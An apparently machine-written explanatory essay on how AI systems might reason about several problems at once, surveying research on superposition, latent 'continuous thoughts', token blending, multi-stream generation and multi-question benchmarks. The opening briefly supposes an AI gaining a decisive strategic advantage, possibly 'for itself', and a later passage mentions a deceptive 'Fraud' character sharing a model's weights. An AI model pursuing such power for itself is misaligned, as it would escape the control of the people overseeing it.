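# Breadth of simultaneous reasoning in advanced AI systems and its strategic implications

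## What it means to reason about many things at once

A line of reasoning is a sequence of inferences aimed at answering one question, and it can turn out right or wrong independently of other lines. The breadth of an AI system is the number of distinct lines of reasoning it pursues in the same period. Breadth interests strategists because governments, armies and large companies face many problems at once and cope by employing many people. An AI system that worked on diplomacy, medicine and computer security in the same hour, and used what it found in one field to help with the others, might gain a lead over every rival, either for its owner or for itself.

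In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 but might not today.

People discussing breadth easily confuse three abilities: knowing many fields, working on many things at once, and combining the results. An encyclopedia covers every field but doesn't work on any problems. The specialists in a large hospital treat hundreds of patients at once, but a finding in one ward may never reach the next. A pharmacist combines results by noticing that patients in two wards fell ill after doses from the same batch.

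### How a language model produces text

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the steps for non-specialists in *PatchLens*. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four.) It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers then revises. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. At each layer, a position can also draw on the hidden states of earlier positions, but not later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one token from that distribution.

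A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to prediction. To get a second token, the software appends the first to the input and runs the network again.

Within a single pass, a model's layers run one after another, but each layer handles all the positions of the input together, and several computations can proceed in the same layers at once. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example, in which the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's own account is therefore a poor guide to how many computations are going on inside it, and measuring breadth requires other evidence.

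Between passes there is no such freedom. Every token requires a complete pass, and that pass depends on the tokens before it, which is why *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) describes generation as a chain of sequentially dependent computations. In symbols, the probability of a text of $T$ tokens is

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where each factor is the work of one pass and needs the outcome of all the earlier ones. The same dependence makes a chain of thought useful. This is the reasoning that a model writes out, token by token, before it answers. Each written step becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as a kind of scratch paper.

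### Four places where breadth could exist

Several lines of reasoning might share one hidden state. A hidden state contains many numbers and can encode several candidate continuations or solutions at once, which researchers call superposition. Anthropic found something similar when Claude wrote rhyming verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude represented rhyming words that fit the topic before it began the second line. It normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that concept, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". These are competing answers to one question, though, which is less than working on several questions at once. Ordinary generation also requires the model to choose one token at the end of every pass. Coconut, a method that *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) contrasts with chain of thought, avoids that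 choice for intermediate steps by keeping them in the hidden state, which it feeds back in as the next input.

A single written chain of thought can also cover several problems, with a paragraph on each or with the problems interleaved. Its tokens come in a single sequence, so the text shows the model switching between problems. But each new token can draw on everything the model has already written about all of them.

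Then there is the possibility of one model writing several texts in the same passes. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream LLMs*, start from the complaint that an ordinary chat model can read, think or act, but only one of these at a time. They trained models on a format like a table, in which each column is a stream and each row is one forward pass, so that every pass adds a token to each output column. In one of their illustrations a user is typing a message about having mixed bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner. The thinking column has reached toxic gas, and the reply column has begun telling the user to stop and leave, while the user is still describing the bathroom stain. For $H$ streams the formula above becomes

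$$p(y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(H)}) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \prod_{t} p\left(y^{(h)}_t \mid y^{(h)}_{<t}, \{y^{(h')}_{<t}\}_{h' \neq h}\right),$$

which means that each new token depends on the past of its own stream and on the past of all the others. An earlier design, Multiverse, lets a model split its reasoning into branches that start from the same text but cannot see each other's unfinished work. The extra columns cost little time, because the limit on running a large model is usually the speed of memory and not of arithmetic. In the illustrations that Su and colleagues give, however, the columns all serve one conversation. That is simultaneous reading, thinking and speaking, and it leaves open how well a model would do with a different subject in every column.

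The last and most ordinary way to reason about many things at once is to run many copies of a model. An instance is one running copy with its own context, the text it can see. An agent is an instance that can use tools and act over many steps. Agents that divide work and exchange messages form an agent team, and a very large team is often called a swarm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which its developer says can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Instances don't share what they work out unless something passes it between them.

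### Switching quickly and working simultaneously

Suppose a system receives three matters at nine in the morning: a trade dispute over a chemical, a drug trial with an unexpected side effect, and a fault in a hospital's software. If one instance writes 25 tokens a second, it writes 90,000 an hour. A single instance that switches between the matters, working on one at a time and dividing its time evenly, will have written 30,000 tokens of reasoning on each by ten o'clock. Someone who checks only then will see progress on all three and could easily conclude that the system worked on them simultaneously. Three instances, one for each matter, would have written 90,000 tokens on each, or 270,000 in all.

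Switching between tasks can be distinguished from simultaneous work by giving a system a second task while it is busy with the first and checking whether the first slows down. It must slow down if the system is switching. Simultaneous work need not slow the first task but may make its results less accurate, an effect called interference. Counting tokens will not reveal this effect, so a fair test of breadth must measure how many answers are correct.

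How much the difference matters depends on the work. If the trial's statisticians need forty minutes to send their data, an instance that turns to the trade dispute in the meantime loses almost no time. But if all three matters each need an hour of hard thought before the same deadline, an instance that switches between them has much less time for each. Speed can also substitute for breadth. A system that does one thing at a time, but does each ten times as fast as a rival's staff, may stay ahead of them on all three.

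Separate tasks may turn out to be connected. Suppose the software fault has corrupted the drug trial's dosage records, so that the side effect is really an overdose. An instance with both matters in its context has a good chance of noticing. Three separate instances will notice only if the one repairing the software tells the one studying the trial about the dosage records. Separate instances get the most work done, but without further effort they are also the most likely to miss the connection. Parallel streams fall in between, since each can read what the others have written up to the previous step.

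### How people manage

People are worse at reasoning about many things at once than they tend to think. The psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed the evidence in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). In the standard experiment, a person responds to two signals in quick succession, for instance by pressing a key for a tone and then naming a letter. The closer together the signals are, the longer the second response takes, often by nearly a millisecond for each millisecond cut from the gap. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

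*Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* explains that researchers usually divide each task into perceiving the signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. They ask which stage can handle only one task at a time. Pashler argues that response selection has this limit, as do memory retrieval and some other mental operations. He compares it to a bank with a single teller, who can serve only one customer at a time. The second customer can fill in a deposit slip while the teller is busy, and does not have to wait while the first customer counts the money afterwards. In an experiment by Pashler and Christian, people answered the first signal with either one key press or a sequence of three, and the second signal aloud. The sequence took about 489 milliseconds longer to complete than the single press, but it delayed the spoken answer by only 64 milliseconds.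 This is what one would expect if the second task has to wait for the first response to be selected, but not for it to be carried out.

These tasks take about a second, so the findings may not extend to a diplomat handling three crises. Pashler does mention informal studies in which silently subtracting seven over and over interfered badly with tasks that required choosing a response, so deliberate thought may well depend on the same limited process. Researchers still dispute whether the limit is fixed. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts the view that it belongs to the structure of the mind with the view that people adopt one-at-a-time processing as a strategy. Switching between tasks also impairs performance, and Janczyk and Kunde (2020) distinguish this additional effect from the effects of overlapping tasks and of mixing two tasks in the same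 period.

A language model is loosely similar, in that it runs many computations in parallel and then chooses a single token. Pashler conjectured that a network might be unable to select two responses at once because the same output units cannot settle into two states. Engineers can get around this limit in a model by training it to write in more columns or by starting another copy of it, but they can do neither with a person.

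### When many instances count as one system

Whether a thousand copies of a model working on a thousand questions count as one system reasoning about a thousand things depends on what counts as one system. Arbel and colleagues imagine an AI agent that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's home internet connection, and they ask whether the copies are one agent or seventeen. Hardware does not settle the question, because one conversation can move between chips in several data centres. The experiments in *models differ in identity propensities* use six possible boundaries for a single AI: the instance, the weights, all the instances running at one time, the family of models across versions, the character, and the model together with its memory, tools and social context. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a scheme by the philosopher David Chalmers that adds the thread, a sequence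 of instances that continue one conversation even if the underlying model changes along the way.

For questions about power, three criteria do most of the work: shared weights, shared information and a common goal.

Copies of an AI model share weights, the numbers set by training, so they have the same knowledge and probably the same blind spots. But shared weights are not enough to make them one agent. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, describes how the same weights can support both the polite assistant Claude and a sneaky character it calls Fraud. Rival companies can also rent the same model, and their copies will then work against each other.

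Copies of an AI system can share information to varying degrees. Copies that never exchange anything are just similar reasoners working separately, but if they read and write a common set of notes, they can build on one another's results.

Arbel and colleagues put the most weight on goals, and explain why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to whatever Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one. Arbel and colleagues are concerned with legal liability, but the test of shared goals seems at least as apt for a contest between states or companies, where it matters whose goals each AI copy's work serves. The test is hard to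 apply because two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one, and researchers cannot yet determine a model's goals from its weights.

The question to answer about a system's breadth depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If a system is one instance, the question is how many lines of reasoning its network can carry before interference spoils them. If a system is every copy that shares information and a goal, it can carry thousands of lines, given enough chips, and the open question is whether the copies can divide the work sensibly and combine the results. By that wider definition, a government ministry is also a single system, because it has hundreds of people working on different matters with shared files and sometimes a common purpose. The copies' breadth would then give their owner an advantage only to the extent that they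 divide the work, do it and combine the results better than the ministry does.

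## Several tasks or thoughts inside one network

If a single forward pass could carry several lines of reasoning, one instance of a model could pursue them all at once with almost no extra computation. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, found that language models can do something like this for one token, an ability they called task superposition.

Xiong and colleagues' experiments rely on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The examples normally all illustrate the same task, but the researchers mixed 20 examples of each of several tasks in random order. In one mix, every example added two numbers, with the sum written in numerals or in English, French or Spanish words. The prompt ended with "91 + 83 →".

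That query has four right answers. Llama-3 70B gave them probabilities of 52%, 22%, 13% and 11%, leaving 2% for everything else. In another mix, the query was the name of a country, and the examples called for its capital, its continent or its name in upper case. Xiong and colleagues tried four such mixes on Llama-3 70B, GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B. In each mix, every model typically gave appreciable probability to the right answers for at least two tasks. The split was often uneven. GPT-3.5 strongly favoured capitals, for example, and when some examples called for the last letter of a word, all three models gave that answer a probability near zero.

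Xiong and colleagues summarise the behaviour as a weighted sum, which they describe as a simplification:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) \approx \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The addition mix does not require much breadth, because a model could compute 174 once and divide its probability only among the languages for writing it. The country mix is harder to explain without breadth, because a capital and a continent are different facts, and the network must retrieve both to give both a high probability. But each retrieval is short, and the network does not have to build on either result.

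Models do not need to see mixed prompts in training to behave this way. Xiong and colleagues trained a small model, with about 86 million parameters, to copy one character from a string of eight. Each training prompt contained examples of a single task, such as copying the second character. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of examples for copying the second and the sixth character, the model split its probability about evenly between the two answers.

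In a test by Xiong and colleagues, larger Qwen-1.5 models generally handled more tasks at once. The models, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, were given a two-digit number and examples of six things to do with such a number: repeat it, negate it, add one, subtract one, double it or square it. The researchers counted how many of the six right answers were among each model's six most probable outputs. The count rose with model size, with one small exception. The larger models' probabilities also matched the proportions of the tasks in the examples more closely.

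They also proved that a seven-layer network can perform $K$ tasks in superposition if each layer has $K$ attention heads, the units through which one position in the text draws on others. In their construction, different heads apply each task to every example in the prompt and compare the results with the given answers. When a task's result matches an example's answer, the network sets that task's marker for the example to one. It then averages each task's markers across the examples and uses the averages to weight the tasks' answers to the new query. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them.

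The superposition ends when the model starts to write. Suppose the French answer to 91 + 83 has a weight of 0.1, and the software happens to pick its first token. By Bayes' rule, the weights of the tasks then change to

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{token}) \propto P(\text{token} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Once a French word is chosen, the weight of French jumps from 0.1 to nearly 1, because that word is almost certain if the task is to answer in French and almost impossible otherwise. The next pass continues in French, and the other three answers are lost. Xiong and colleagues call this generation collapse. The software could restart from the first token of each of the other answers, but then the model would be writing several texts, which is a different kind of breadth.

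### Two chains of steps in one answer

Generation collapse would not matter if the results of two computations could be combined into a single token. To test whether GPT-3.5 could do this, two researchers asked it for sums such as $f(f(x)) + g(g(y))$ without letting it write out any steps. Each function was a permutation, a list that pairs every number in a range with a number from the same range. If $f$ takes 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, then $f(f(1))$ is 5. If $g$ takes 2 to 6 and 6 to 4, then $g(g(2))$ is 4, so the correct answer for $f(f(1)) + g(g(2))$ is 9.

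The design separates serial from parallel work. Each application of $f$ uses the previous result, and the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. The chains for $f$ and $g$ do not depend on each other, so a network that can follow one chain for six steps might follow two chains for five steps each, ten in all, if it can work on both at once.

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on examples of the task. After 900 examples, it could follow a single permutation of 30 numbers for up to six steps, though its accuracy fell with each one. The sum of two chains was so hard that the researchers shortened the permutations to six numbers and added easier cases to the training. Even then, GPT-3.5 managed one step of each function almost perfectly but could not manage two of each. At most, it had some success with one step of $f$ and two of $g$, a total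 of three steps compared with six for a single chain. It failed at two steps of $f$ and one of $g$, for no reason the researchers could find.

Two other kinds of problem gave no better evidence of parallel reasoning. When additions and multiplications alternated, the model could handle five operations on one quantity, but with two quantities it could handle only about three operations on one and one on the other. It also failed at almost every version of a problem with pairs of number sequences, each defined by a recursive rule.

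One reader objected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might adjust only a small part of the model, and pointed out that other networks have learned to process several inputs at once. The researchers replied that those networks were trained far more heavily, and that their own results showed only what GPT-3.5 does with a little training. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. It did learn to add at least 50 numbers in one pass, so it can handle many items at once when the work on each is simple, but it failed when each item needed its own chain of steps.

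### Feeding the hidden state back

A model that writes out its reasoning gets more serial steps but must commit to one token at a time. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how committing to a single path makes precise computation possible but risks an early misstep. Coconut was an attempt to get the extra serial steps without having to commit to a token at each one.

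Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced the method, called Coconut, in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. After an ordinary model chooses a token, its next pass receives that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input. Coconut instead feeds the final hidden state from one pass into the next. Hao and colleagues call each reused state a continuous thought. Other researchers use the terms latent reasoning or latent tokens.

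Training proceeds in stages. The model first learns from worked solutions in ordinary text. One or more continuous thoughts then replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. At every stage, only the remaining text counts towards the model's training score, so a continuous thought doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced as long as it helps the model predict the text that follows.

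Hao and colleagues tested a fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. For example, the model might be told that every dax is a wug and a zug, and that every wug is a blicket, and then have to decide whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. The puzzles are hard because some links lead nowhere. When GPT-2 wrote out its steps, it often followed the wrong branch or invented a link that was not in the puzzle. With continuous thoughts, it made fewer of these mistakes and got more answers right. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch back to words partway through, its continuous thoughts seemed to encode several possible next steps. They likened this to breadth-first search, which examines everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on.

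### A search worked by hand

*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proved that a network with only two layers can carry out such a search. The search takes place on a directed graph, which is a set of points, or nodes, joined by one-way arrows. The network receives the list of arrows, a starting node and two candidate destinations, and must identify which destination can be reached from the start.

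Let $V_c$ be the set of nodes within $c$ steps of the start, and let $u_v$ be the embedding of node $v$. The embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Zhu and colleagues showed that there are weights for which the continuous thought after $c$ steps is exactly

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v.$$

The first layer copies the start and end of each arrow to one position in the text. The second layer compares the current thought with the start of every arrow and, where they match, adds the arrow's end to the thought. A filter then removes nodes with very little weight and gives the rest equal weight.

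Take the arrows A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, and ask whether F or H can be reached from A. At the outset the state contains only A. Two arrows leave A, so the first continuous thought is

$$t_1 = \frac{u_A + u_B + u_C}{\sqrt{3}},$$

in which each node has a weight of about 0.577.

The network computes the second thought by comparing $t_1$ with the start of each arrow. The match is 0.577 for the four arrows that leave A, B or C, and zero for those that leave E or G. In an idealised version, each of the four matching arrows receives a quarter of the network's attention, so the network adds 0.25 each of B, C, D and E. The state now contains 0.577 of A, 0.827 each of B and C, and 0.25 each of D and E. The filter sets all five weights to 1, and rescaling the state to length 1 makes each of them $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.447.

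The third thought adds F, and the six weights become $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.408. The network then compares this state with the two candidates. The match is 0.408 for F and zero for H, so the network answers F.

A written chain of thought that started with C would also take three steps: C, E and F. If it started with B, it would reach a dead end at D, have to go back, and need five. Continuous thoughts always take three steps here. In general, they need only as many steps as the graph's diameter, which is the greatest distance from any node to another node reachable from it. For a network with a fixed number of layers, the best known method using written tokens takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zhu and colleagues did not rule out a faster written method.

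All these branches are part of answering one question, and the network treats every node the same way. That is much easier than reasoning about a trade dispute and a drug trial in the same state, where each would need different operations. The final thought also records that the search reached F but not the path it took.

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on puzzles from ProsQA. With continuous thoughts, it solved nearly all of them. Models that wrote out their steps solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve, where guessing would give 50%. The continuous thoughts were much more similar to the embeddings of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones, and most similar to those of the nodes the search had just reached. The training examples showed only the best path, so the model had learned to keep the alternatives without being told to.

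### Blending words in larger models

Coconut requires a lot of training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed a way to get a similar effect from existing models with none. At each step of the reasoning, the next input is a blend of the embeddings of all the tokens the model might have chosen, in proportion to their probabilities:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_{k} p_k\, e_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$ and $e_k$ is its embedding. Zhang and colleagues argue that this approximates an average over every chain of thought the model could have written. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and the first reasoning token $t$, the approximation is

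$$\sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t) \approx p\Big(y \,\Big|\, x, \sum_{t} p(t \mid x)\, t\Big).$$

This holds only if the model responds to a blend of two words with the same blend of its responses to each.

Soft Thinking raised the average score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, from 83.84% to 86.32% across four mathematics and science tests. This was the largest gain Zhang and colleagues reported.

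Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, used the same software and got the opposite result. Over eight tests, QwQ-32B averaged 82.35% with ordinary sampling and 80.06% with Soft Thinking. A DeepSeek model of the same size fell from 78.50% to 72.13%. Small samples partly explain the disagreement. On the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 contest problems, Soft Thinking scored 83.33% in one study and 76.67% in the other, a difference of two problems.

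The stronger evidence comes from inside the model. Over nearly a million reasoning steps, Wu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B's prediction after a blend of tokens was almost the same as its prediction after only the most likely token in that blend. The prediction after the second most likely token was often about as different from these as possible. They also made blends by hand, with 60% of one word and 40% of another. The first two or three layers showed signs of both words' continuations, but the 60% word dominated in the later layers. Because the leading word also determines what comes next, its lead grows, and Soft Thinking ends up close to always choosing the most likely token.

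In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) came to the same view. At every fiftieth step of Soft Thinking, they ran QwQ-32B once with the blend and once with only the most likely token in its place. The resulting hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

This is partly because there was little to blend. The average entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they were spread, was 0.18 nats, equivalent to mixing two words in a ratio of about 96 to 4. When the weights were more evenly spread, it was often between punctuation marks or prepositions. The figure of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat a more even blend.

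In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) put blends of words into a question asking what colour the thing was. One blend was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". A model that kept the proportions would answer red with 50% probability, and green and blue with 25% each. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the model's prediction was 99.5% red.

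### Why models settle on one token

Each position in the training data holds exactly one token, and the text that follows is consistent with that token alone. After "blood", a passage may go on to wounds or transfusions, but it never continues as though the word had been half "blood" and half "sky". So a network loses nothing in training by treating a point between the representations of two words as whichever word is nearer, and it benefits from keeping similar words distinct.

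Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-1B, an open model with saved copies from different points in its training. They fed it equal blends of randomly chosen tokens. In the fully trained model, the uncertainty of the prediction dropped sharply in the last layers, while in a copy with random weights it stayed near its maximum. Across the saved copies, the drop grew gradually over training.

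Backour scored how faithfully models preserve a blend of two words, from 1 for exact preservation to 0 for switching from one word to the other at the halfway point. The score fell from 0.63 for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, to 0.13 for one with 27 billion. Untrained networks of the same designs scored 0.82 and 0.61. Google's Gemma 4 models also did worse as they got larger. This looks like the opposite of what Xiong and colleagues found about size, but Backour made the input itself ambiguous, whereas Xiong's team used prompts of ordinary words and the alternatives appeared only in the output.

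Even a network that passed a blend through its layers perfectly would lose it when generating text. The step that turns scores into probabilities is exponential, and its result determines the next blend, so small differences can compound. Suppose there are two words, A and B. Let $u$ be the share of A minus the share of B, so that $u$ is 1 when the blend is all A and $-1$ when it is all B. Backour showed that the blend then changes from step to step according to

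$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{b_t + L_t u_t}{2}\right),$$

where $L_t$ measures how much A and B differ in what they predict next and $b_t$ is any bias that they share.

With no bias and $L = 4$, a blend of 55% A and 45% B becomes 98% A within six steps. If $L$ is below 2, the blend also fails, but by drifting toward an even split. With $L = 1$, a 70:30 blend becomes 60:40, then 55:45, then 52:48. A 30:70 blend drifts to the same split, so the information about which word was ahead is lost. In the two models that Backour measured, $L$ stayed mostly above 2, where the leading word takes over.

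A correction is possible in principle, but it has to change with the context. Backour proved that a correction needs at least $K - 1$ separate pieces of information about the context if changes in context can shift a blend of $K$ alternatives in every possible direction. Holding more alternatives would then require more control at every step.

### Taking the continuous thoughts away

Coconut never turns its continuous thoughts into word probabilities, so it avoids the compounding that Backour describes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore asked whether Coconut models depend on these thoughts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on ProsQA with Coconut's method. When they deleted the continuous thoughts and had the models answer immediately, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

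GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without its continuous thoughts, and 85.3% when it had learned to write out its steps. Coconut's advantage on this test must therefore come from something about the training rather than from a search before the model answers. Probing the hidden states supported this. When GPT-2 wrote out its reasoning, the next link in the chain was the leading candidate in the early steps, and the final answer led only at the end. In the Coconut version, the final answer led from the start. The model had apparently learned a shortcut that produced the answer in one pass, and the continuous thoughts only preserved that answer.

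Models that had never learned ordinary language behaved differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. In a repeat with three training runs, the averages were 96.0% and 30.9%. Guessing between the two candidates would give about 50%, so deleting the thoughts must also have disrupted the network in some other way, and the drop overstates the search's contribution. The contents of the thoughts are better evidence of search, because they put the most weight on the correct next node but still put substantial weight on its wrong neighbours, much as in the model that Zhu and colleagues trained.

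The networks still used superposition when they had first learned to write out the steps of these puzzles, so learning to predict the next token is not enough by itself to prevent it. General pretraining may prevent it because it is much longer and more varied, but the experiments do not settle that.

Width mattered more than depth. The width of a network is the number of values in its hidden state, and its depth is the number of layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues compared four networks of about 15 million parameters each, trading one for the other:

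| Layers | Width | Accuracy with continuous thoughts | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

The deep, narrow networks were less accurate and hardly used their continuous thoughts. No network with a width of 64 or less scored above 68.3%, even with twelve layers.

The worked graph suggests why. Each node needed its own direction, at right angles to the others, so that the network could add nodes to the state and still tell them apart. A state with 320 values can hold at most 320 such directions. More can fit if they are only roughly at right angles, but then each node's signal overlaps slightly with the others. Extra layers allow more processing of the state but do not increase its capacity.

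### Newer ways to train

Wu and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for Soft Thinking: adding random noise to the weights before blending, so that the most likely token does not always get the largest weight. With the best kind of noise, all three models they tested beat ordinary sampling, by about 0.4 to 1 percentage point on average. This shows that blends can be useful, but not that the model follows several paths, since the noise may only make a single path more varied. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to similar noisy blends, and warns that reasoning may degrade or become repetitive when a blend is too unlike those the model has encountered.

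*MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) gave the model a more definite target. Each continuous thought has to match a weighted blend of all the tokens in one written step, with weights that shrink along the step to preserve the tokens' order. In "2+2=4", for example, the weights might be 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. The two 2s then total 1.81, which only the first and third positions can produce. Because different steps have different targets, the model cannot fill every thought with the same answer, as the fine-tuned Coconut models seem to have done.

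MUX beat earlier latent methods in all 32 comparisons on arithmetic problems, and in 15 of them it also beat models that wrote out their steps. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, MUX scored lower than written steps on the main test (68.1% against 71.7%) but higher on the other three.

In these arithmetic problems, though, each continuous thought holds consecutive pieces of a single solution, which shortens one line of reasoning without adding another. *SuperThoughts* (2026) does the same by packing reasoning tokens in pairs, which halves the number of passes.

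Two search problems came closer to a test of breadth. In one, the model receives a list of numbers and must find the smallest non-negative total it can make by putting a plus or minus sign in front of each. For 3, 5 and 7, the answer is 1, from 3 + 5 − 7. The first two numbers already give four running totals (8, 2, −2 and −8), and the model has only one continuous thought per number, so it cannot cover them all by following one total at a time. MUX scored 99.6%, against 84.6% for written steps. On the other problem, a version of the card game 24, the scores were 88.7% and 84.3%.

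*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which two older methods, Coconut and the related CODI, gained nothing from training on several valid solutions to each problem. If their continuous thoughts could hold several solutions at once, the extra examples should have helped.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues question whether blending tokens is the right aim. A state halfway between two kinds of bracket represents uncertainty about punctuation rather than two ways of solving a problem. They suggest useful parallel reasoning would have to superpose whole strategies, which none of these methods attempts directly.

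Such strategies would also be hard to detect. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looks for competing answers only in yes-or-no questions, because open-ended arithmetic produces too many different answers to analyse the same way. This method favours simple puzzles, and most of the positive results also come from small models. The networks that clearly searched in superposition had two to twelve layers and no general knowledge, and the arithmetic results for MUX stop at 8 billion parameters. The evidence against superposition extends to models with about 30 billion parameters. Frontier models can solve increasingly hard problems without writing out their steps, but that does not show whether they can work on several unrelated problems in the same pass.

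## Several problems in one chain of reasoning

A model that cannot work on several problems in one forward pass may still work through them one after another in a single chain of thought. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured how well this works by joining questions from existing tests into a single prompt.

Pan and colleagues gave these prompts to 34 models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, and drew the questions from seven tests of mathematics, science and programming. Each prompt contained up to twelve easy questions or up to five hard ones, followed by the instruction "Answer the above questions one by one." Each question appeared in every position across the prompts. They scored each answer separately, so one wrong answer did not make the whole prompt count as wrong.

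On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the extra questions did almost no harm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.20% on single questions and averaged 96.16% over the longer prompts, while OpenAI's o4-mini went from 93.71% to 93.07%. On the 2024 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.66% to 52.49% and o4-mini from 73.33% to 49.69%. (o4-mini's scores for the individual prompt lengths average 52.9%, so one of its figures must be wrong.)

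The averages don't show how the loss grows with each added question. The table gives the AIME accuracy for each number of questions per prompt, along with the number of correct answers per prompt, which is the accuracy multiplied by the number of questions.

| Questions in prompt | DeepSeek-R1: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1: right answers | o4-mini: accuracy | o4-mini: right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
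| 1 | 81.66% | 0.82 | 73.33% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 66.67% | 1.33 | 62.50% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 57.78% | 1.73 | 53.89% | 1.62 |
| 4 | 54.17% | 2.17 | 52.50% | 2.10 |
| 5 | 31.33% | 1.57 | 42.67% | 2.13 |

Adding questions to a prompt increases the total number of right answers up to four questions. With five, DeepSeek-R1 answers fewer correctly than it does with three. Five separate instances, each given one question, would answer about 4.1 correctly in total.

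The S in REST stands for "simultaneous", but the models follow a prompt to answer in sequence. The test therefore measures how problems interfere with each other when a model works through them one after another. It does not show whether a model can reason about two problems at the same moment.

### Why the extra questions do harm

Pan and colleagues mainly blame overthinking, reasoning that continues long after it has stopped being useful. They divided the AIME responses by question and counted the tokens in each part. DeepSeek-R1, which held up fairly well, wrote less about the first question when others followed it. A much smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, often used so many tokens on the first question that it had few left for the rest, and its accuracy fell from 54.17% to 16.53%.

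Two other results fit this account. Models did better when the easy questions came first. When given nine questions at once from MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason briefly scored 67.11%, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 22.40%.

But lack of room cannot be the whole explanation. The models could write up to 32,000 tokens. When Pan and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000 for just two of them, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 16.17% on the AIME prompts, slightly less than before, and the 32-billion-parameter version went from 52.51% to 52.75%. If long reasoning about the first question lowered scores by using up the space, the higher limit should have helped. DeepSeek-R1 seldom hit the limit. It failed mainly by making reasoning errors and skipping questions, and it often addressed only the first one. Skipped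 questions are weak evidence of how much a model can reason about, and a user could fix them by asking again.

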